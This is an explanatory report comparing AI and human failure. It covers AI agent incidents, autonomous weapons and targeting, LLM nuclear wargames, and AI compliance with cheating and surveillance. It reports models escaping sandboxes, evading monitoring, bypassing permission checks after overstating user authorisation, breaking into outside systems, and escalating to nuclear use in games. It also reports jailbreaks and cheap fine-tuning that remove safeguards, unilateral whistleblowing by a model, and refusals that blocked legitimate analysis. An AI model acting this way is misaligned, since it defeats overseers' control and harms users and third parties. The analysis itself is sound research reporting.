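The Hugging Face attack led AI companies to search their records for similar behaviour. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including some in which models had escaped from sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. The figure came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts and tests in which companies deliberately provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

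Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so there can be many incidents even if the rate is low. For example, a rate of 4 percent over 500,000 runs would give 20,000 incidents.

Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asked about the incidents outside that harmless majority. If 95 percent of 20,000 incidents were harmless, 1,000 would remain. Some had certainly affected outsiders, since OpenAI's agents had by then leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called for a temporary recall of general-purpose agents. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

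A finding of "no known harm" also depends on how well a company searches. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026, and the company didn't discover this until August. Its first search had missed the records of that test. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew of.

The rate of such cases depends heavily on the denominator. The first three cases involved six runs, found among roughly 141,000 tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. Dividing the seven runs in all four cases by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts came from work that gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone.

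### Why test results do not give the rate in ordinary use

Mills also reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one test. Anthropic built the test to provoke escapes, using tasks that a model could not complete from inside the sandbox. The 1.5 percent applies only to such tasks, so to estimate how often the model would attempt an escape in ordinary use, one would first have to multiply it by the share of ordinary tasks that cannot be completed inside the sandbox.

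For example, if that share were one in 1,000, there would be 15 attempts per million tasks, and an operator running 10 million tasks a day would have 150 a day. The true number could be lower because public products have extra safeguards, or higher because users may provoke attempts in ways the test does not cover.

The table gives the results of several tests, and its last row gives a figure from real use. "Mythos" models are Anthropic's most capable, and the company restricts access to them.

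| Situation | What counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise with open internet access | Unapproved actions that affected real people or organisations | Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43 runs) |
| Simulated replay of a real incident | A severely harmful action | Mythos 5 | about 80% |
| Simulated replay of a real incident | A severely harmful action | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |
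| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Using files or credentials from outside | Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Using files or credentials from outside | Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Using files or credentials from outside | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Tasks impossible inside the sandbox | Trying to escape | Opus 5.5 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's own internal use | Working around safety controls | Mythos 5.1 | under 0.01% |

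The first row comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines that test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be between about 11 and 35 percent. Unlike the simulations, this test affected real people.

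The figures for weakened sandboxes improved greatly between models. Help Net Security reported a rate of 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, which is about a twelfth of the rate for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model may behave better when it identifies a test in its reasoning.

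The definition of misconduct also matters, because a model can reach outside its sandbox without going on to misuse what it finds. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple precautions, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent.

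The figure closest to ordinary work comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. During internal use, monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it covered. The model did so to finish users' tasks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. At just under that rate, 100 million outputs would include almost 10,000 such cases. The figure does not measure how serious the cases were, and it leaves out any that the monitoring missed. It also cannot be compared with a human rate, because employers do not publish how often their staff bypass security controls to get a job done.

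## Lethal weapons: machine and human decisions to kill

In 2006, a mental-health team working for the US Army's Surgeon General anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

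| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture is acceptable if it saves a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

### A robot without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin relies on this survey in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which argue that future robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. When a car approaches a checkpoint too fast, a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait, because the army would lose only a machine. It would also feel no anger over a dead friend, and in a mixed unit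 it could record abuses that soldiers keep quiet about.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of the mission, and blocks any that would break them. Arkin does not claim that anyone has built a robot good enough to use this way, and has supported a moratorium until someone builds one.

The survey shows that soldiers could behave better, but it covers attitudes and mostly minor abuse. It does not give a rate of wrongful killings per encounter or compare soldiers with robots. The ethical governor would also work only if the robot could tell civilians from fighters. If the software classified a farmer's shovel as a rifle, a rule against shooting civilians would not protect him.

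Part of Arkin's argument supports remote control as much as autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled vehicle can wait at the checkpoint as safely as a robot can, since the car endangers nobody. Freedom from anger, however, requires taking the decision away from a person. Critics such as Human Rights Watch reply that this would also remove compassion, which sometimes leads soldiers to hold fire when the rules allow them to shoot.

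### Recommending a target and attacking it

Armies already use AI in targeting, but in most known systems a person still decides whether to attack. Software that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, even if people accept all of its suggestions.

| System | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Labels possible targets and suggests weapons | Review targets and order strikes |
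| Lavender (Israel), according to press reports | Marks people as suspected militants | Approve names and order strikes |
| Ukrainian semi-autonomous drones | Help to find or follow a target | Command the final strike |
| Patriot air defence in automatic mode | Classifies incoming objects and fires | Switch the mode on, and can intervene |

Only Patriot in automatic mode is clearly an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls such weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). However, Swissinfo reports that neither the ICRC nor the United Nations could confirm that anyone had used the kind now being discussed in Geneva. Air defences that fire at missiles have existed for decades, so the disagreement is probably about weapons that seek out and attack people or vehicles. Tan (2026)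 complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the system's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

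On 2 April another battery tracked what seemed to be a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready, but nobody ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, an alarming error rate of 18 percent. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, instead considered the number of opportunities for error. It reasoned that with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries, the batteries had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low probability of error per observation could produce a few deaths.

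People also mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones when they identify them by sight. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew close to two American Black Hawk helicopters to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died, almost nine times as many as in the Patriot shootdowns.

Direct comparisons between software and people are rare, and in the best-known one, people did better. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, so it made two and a half times as many mistakes. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions may well do better, and an analyst who checks the software's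 labels can catch some of its errors.

A system that performs badly in unfamiliar conditions is more dangerous if it gives no sign that it is failing. Livingstone also reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. An operator who relied on that figure would have expected one mistake in every ten judgments, but the system made seven or eight. The general who described the test blamed unsuitable training data.

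The Ukrainian drone companies that Livingstone interviewed leave the final decision to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of one of them, Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. But Matviyuk wants more autonomy in drones, and thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets in the open.

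### One operator, many weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they never misidentified anyone, because a few people could launch a very large attack. An attack with a million rifles needs a million soldiers to aim them, but small autonomous drones need no individual supervision, so the size of an attack depends on how many drones someone can buy and transport. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell estimated that a shipping container could hold a million such weapons, and concluded that they would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction.

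The Rwandan genocide of 1994 shows how much labour mass killing used to require. Killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and small arms murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, or roughly one for every three victims. With Russell's weapons, a few dozen people might attempt something similar.

Small groups can already kill on that scale with nuclear weapons or fleets of bombers. Russell replies that nuclear weapons are expensive, hard to obtain, and destroy places an attacker may want to keep. Small drones could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnicity. But their range is short, and defenders can shoot them down or block them with nets. No one has yet used autonomous drones in anything like the numbers Russell describes, so the argument is about what the technology makes possible.

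There is better evidence that AI has multiplied the output of people who choose targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before.

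Mistaken strikes also increase tenfold unless the error rate falls. Their total over a whole war might rise less if intense bombing ended the fighting sooner or commanders ran out of worthwhile targets.

### Escalation faster than commanders can follow

Scharre's main worry is a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market flash crash of 2010. For example, two rival navies might send autonomous vessels into the same strait. If one vessel fires a warning shot, the other side's software might treat it as an attack and return fire, and nearby vessels on both sides might join in. This could happen even if each system follows its instructions exactly. Both governments keep their programs secret, so neither can test beforehand how its software will interact with the other's. Scharre points out that no referee can stop a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading for all parties.

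No known war has started this way. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that tested the idea with human players, who commanded forces with varying degrees of autonomy. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, which would make it tempting to hand over control when escalation is most dangerous. A single game cannot show how likely this is in reality.

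Time to think does not guarantee restraint either. European governments had about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo in June 1914 and the outbreak of general war. But they could have used those weeks to prevent it, whereas commanders in a flash war might have only minutes.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Requiring a human to approve every attack offers little protection if the human approves everything. In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham in which six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

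According to the sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would have had no real connection to either group.

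The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the army has not released its records and the officers are anonymous. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not a death toll.

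Even if the officers' account is accurate, some of the harm came from human decisions. They said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the army also disputes. One source trusted the system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument. The source added that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made things easier. Arkin expects a lack of emotion to prevent wrongful killing, but here it may also have made killing easier to approve.

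Researchers cannot tell whether Lavender was worse than human judgement because no error rate is public for analysts who chose targets without it. The sources did say the army had previously examined this kind of target much more carefully and reserved the procedure for senior commanders. Automation may therefore have lowered the standard of checking by producing more names than careful reviewers could handle.

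The pace of targeting in Iran raised a similar concern. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and analysts had prepared much of the list long before. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

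### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more. The school was within 100 yards of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

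Many people suspected AI at first because the military had used Maven, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Livingstone reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

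The original mistake was human. The targeting database still listed the site as military, although the school had a public website. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who said the base had probably been on a list compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

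The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's account from three sources, who said the targeting software repeatedly prompted staff to recheck old intelligence. They said the military ignored the prompts for "expediency".

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Officials familiar with the findings listed compressed timelines, heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and the outdated intelligence among the causes. The Pentagon had not published the full investigation by late September, so people outside it cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

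These accounts are compatible. People put a school on a target list, and the speed that AI made possible may have left them less time to take it off. Whether AI added these deaths depends on what would have happened at a slower pace. American forces might still have struck a base that had been on the list for years, but a planner with 100 targets to check that day might have looked at a recent satellite image.

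The strike is also little evidence of how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and an error rate cannot be calculated from one notorious mistake among them. Investigators have not examined the other strikes and may never do so. Livingstone cites a Politico report that the Pentagon had cut the Central Command team that assesses civilian casualties from ten people to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

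### Language models in wargames

Researchers have used games to study decisions they could not test in real life. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is unusual because it has a human baseline. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI's models of the time chose from the same actions in separate simulations.

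The models and the experts agreed considerably overall, but differed significantly on individual actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the model version and the wording of the instructions. When the researchers had a model write a discussion among imaginary team members, the members all agreed with one another. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the outcome, though one would expect it to matter a great deal among people. All of these models are now obsolete.

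Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer language models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intentions and then acted, so it could bluff. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

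At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a full concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats provoked the opponent more often than they deterred it. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games, but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end on a particular turn.

Payne had no human players for comparison. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War wargames and found that the officials and officers who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The models look worse than people by comparison, but the Cold War games had different scenarios and rules, so the size of the gap is unknown.

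The 95 percent figure comes from a game, so it doesn't measure the chance that a model would start a real nuclear war. A game that offers nuclear options and rewards winning makes those options attractive, and models are trained on a lot of fiction and strategy writing in which crises escalate. A model may also recognise that it is playing a game in which nobody dies. Human players know this too, so a comparison like Lamparth's is more informative than a rate from models alone. Even in that comparison, the difference might come from how models and people treat an imaginary war.

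Researchers can use a game to test how a controlled change affects a model's choices. Payne's result with deadlines is valuable because a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer than it was under time pressure. The result also shows that training a model to be polite and helpful does not reliably stop it from choosing nuclear weapons in a game.

The fact that a model knows it is only playing offers limited reassurance, because models can also mistake real situations for exercises. During a security test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it had treated as part of the exercise. An officer who asked a model for advice in a real crisis might likewise get an answer suited to a game. No government is known to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should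 keep control of that decision. Bad advice to a president or a general is therefore a more realistic danger than an automatic launch.

### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

The standard example used to argue for human control is an incident at a Soviet command centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to report to his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. He reported the warning as a false alarm before ground radar could confirm that no missiles were coming. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

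Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and the officers above him might also have doubted the alarm. Still, he used knowledge about how nuclear wars start that nobody had built into the satellite system. Engineers could have programmed the system to distrust an attack by five missiles, but only if they had thought of it beforehand, and they had not foreseen the effect of the sunlight.

Less than five years later, human judgement failed in a similar situation. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. He ordered the crew to fire two missiles, and all 290 people aboard the aircraft died.

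The Navy's investigation attributed the misreading to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people distort information to fit what they expect. Arkin cites this as a kind of error that a robot could avoid. An automatic system using the correct altitude might have held fire, but such systems can also mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, as Patriot did in 2003.

Petrov was right to distrust a machine, but the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe one. Two famous cases cannot show whether distrusting the machine is more often right or wrong, since an officer who correctly dismisses a small false alarm rarely becomes famous. But they show why human control requires more than having a person in the loop. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning and was willing to act on it. A reviewer with 20 seconds per name would seldom have time to find such a reason.

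### The rules in December 2026

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, but senior officials must review some of these weapons before the military develops or fields them.

The government is now expanding their use. In June, President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines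 for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Oversight has not grown at the same rate. By February 2026, the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten posts, according to a government audit cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon has also tried to remove a supplier's limits. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk", a label the company is challenging in court.

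Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most support. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

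The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the laws without automated targeting decisions in mind, and the ICRC wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". A group of government experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be legally binding.

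## Refusal, punishment and repair: what restrains people and AI

Supporters of human control over weapons hope that somebody in the chain of command will refuse a criminal order. Most large wrongs require many people's help, and some of those people may refuse or go to a newspaper. Others hold back because they fear prison or disgrace. AI systems have no such fears and often obey where a person would refuse. But their owners can test them in advance and correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with staff.

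### Asking people and machines to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI respond to requests to cheat. In the basic task, American participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a simple program that they instructed in one of three ways.

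| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were much the same when participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid feeling like a liar, because they never have to tell the machine to lie.

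The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have passed as honest about 14 percent of the time. The 50 percent figure has the same problem, because choosing at random among the three sets of example data would have given 33 percent.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human helper and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for more of it from machines than from humans. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out about 95 percent. In a second task, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the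 Red Cross, the models complied about 60 percent of the time.

Of the 390 people, 55 asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. At these rates, a model would have complied with about 52 of these requests, and human helpers with at most 22. AI therefore more than doubled the probability of harm per request, although the people making the requests were no more dishonest. Köbis and colleagues add that requests will probably increase, because delegating to a machine is so easy.

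The researchers also tried to make the models refuse. The three newer models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Adding an outright ban on misreporting to the end of each user's message worked best. That would be hard to do outside an experiment, because an operator would have to foresee every kind of cheating and forbid each one separately.

All four models are now old, and the stakes in the die-roll task were at most 60 cents. People might refuse less often if their jobs depended on obeying, and models might refuse more often if the request were more serious.

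### How reliable is human refusal?

The psychologist Stanley Milgram found much more obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. Participants were told they were giving increasingly strong electric shocks to another volunteer, who was really an actor, and an experimenter told them to continue. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level, 450 volts, though some may not have believed the shocks were real. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70 percent were willing to go further, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's experiment.

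Milgram's other versions show what made people more or less likely to refuse. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, about one in five participants obeyed to the end. This may explain why the human helpers in the cheating study refused so often, since they received written requests from strangers. When two actors posing as fellow participants rebelled, 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. But when somebody else delivered the shocks and the participant had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 went along with it. Delegating to a machine resembles this last version because the person giving the order is also one step removed from the act.

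Refusals may also be too few to prevent a crime. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion let his men opt out of shooting about 1,500 Jews from the Polish village of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men did so at first, and the battalion carried out the massacre.

Still, a leader takes a risk each time someone refuses and has to be replaced. Suppose a fraud needs five helpers, and 40 percent of people asked agree to take part. On average, the organiser will have to ask 12 or 13 people, and seven or eight will refuse. If each person who refuses has a 10 percent chance of going to the police, there is about an even chance that at least one will. An organiser using AI that agrees 95 percent of the time would need only five or six requests, and nobody else would have to know about the fraud.

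### Surveillance without staff

Carlini has the same worry about governments that spy on their citizens. In 1900, following one dissident took a team of trained people. Wiretaps and the internet reduced the labour, but someone still had to interpret what they collected. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. A language model could read everyone's messages at a small fraction of the cost.

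Using AI for mass surveillance would also remove the workers who might object. Edward Snowden, for example, was a contractor for the National Security Agency when he leaked details of its surveillance programmes to journalists in 2013. Carlini writes that a model "will never refuse to do the work", and that officials could defend mass surveillance by truthfully saying that no human had looked at anyone's data.

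Models do refuse many requests, so "never" is too strong. *AgentHarm*, a 2025 test by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives AI agents plainly criminal tasks, such as finding someone to forge a passport. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost always cheated on request in the die-roll task, refused about 85 percent of these. Its developers seem to have trained it to recognise serious crimes rather than petty dishonesty. However, a standard *jailbreak*, text designed to get around a model's safeguards, reduced its refusal rate to about 17 percent.

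In Anthropic's simulated tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or journalists about apparent fraud when its instructions encouraged bold action and it had the tools to do so. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, several agents stayed out of the attack because they considered it unethical. Refusals can also do harm, as when commercial models declined to help Hugging Face analyse the attack.

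But a government has more options when a model refuses than when an employee does. It can reword the request thousands of times, switch to another model, or download one and retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

The company that supplies the model can also refuse, as Anthropic did when it kept its contract terms against mass domestic surveillance. But this means a few executives make a decision that once involved thousands of employees, and a government can pressure them or switch to a more willing supplier. Still, a supplier's refusal can stop a whole programme at once, whereas the secret police could carry on after any one officer resigned.

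### Mistakes that reviewers don't expect

Many institutions have procedures for catching errors people are known to make. Casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and surgical teams count their instruments before closing a wound. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) that such checks will miss many errors by AI. People tend to make mistakes when they are tired or at the edge of their knowledge, and they often say so when they are out of their depth. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random points. In the essay's example, a model that understands what makes a product profitable may forget what money is. Models' wrong answers also sound as confident as their correct ones.

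The technology writer Om Malik makes a similar point about the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which each safeguard has holes but several layers together stop most accidents. Engineers can arrange the layers well if they know where the holes are, and they have had far more time to learn this about people than about AI.

In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. A human assistant might misread a decision or cite a weak one, but would rarely invent several with plausible names and dates, so a busy lawyer may not think to check that the decisions exist.

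Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, a check that would exhaust a human. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But repetition doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time. The evidence on shared errors suggests that there are many of these, and they can be the same in every copy of the model even when its mistakes are scattered across topics.

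### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Human reviewers often accept wrong advice from a machine, a tendency that psychologists call *automation bias*. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

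Seeing a machine fail doesn't always stop people from relying on it either. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided people to a meeting room, taking a wrong turn on the way for half of them. A fire alarm then went off and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in.

Neither experiment included wrong advice from a person. Junior doctors also defer to mistaken senior ones, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference rather than a particular tendency to trust machines. Dratsch and colleagues included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make. An AI system that is almost always right might be harder to supervise, because reviewers would get out of the habit of checking.

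Investigators have a better chance of finding AI errors afterwards than human ones. A company can keep a complete record of what a model received and produced, then run the same case again with one detail changed. If a surgeon and the nurses remember an operation differently, investigators can't rerun it to find out what happened. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which could deter some requesters. But records help only if someone checks them, and OpenAI was not running its automated monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

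### Who pays when AI does harm

An AI system has no money to pay compensation and no career to lose, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible, usually the developer, the business that uses the system or the individual user.

Companies have sometimes tried to blame their AI systems for harm. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and held that the airline should have taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

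Courts can also divide responsibility. In August 2025, a jury in Florida considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had looked down for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company, mostly as punishment.

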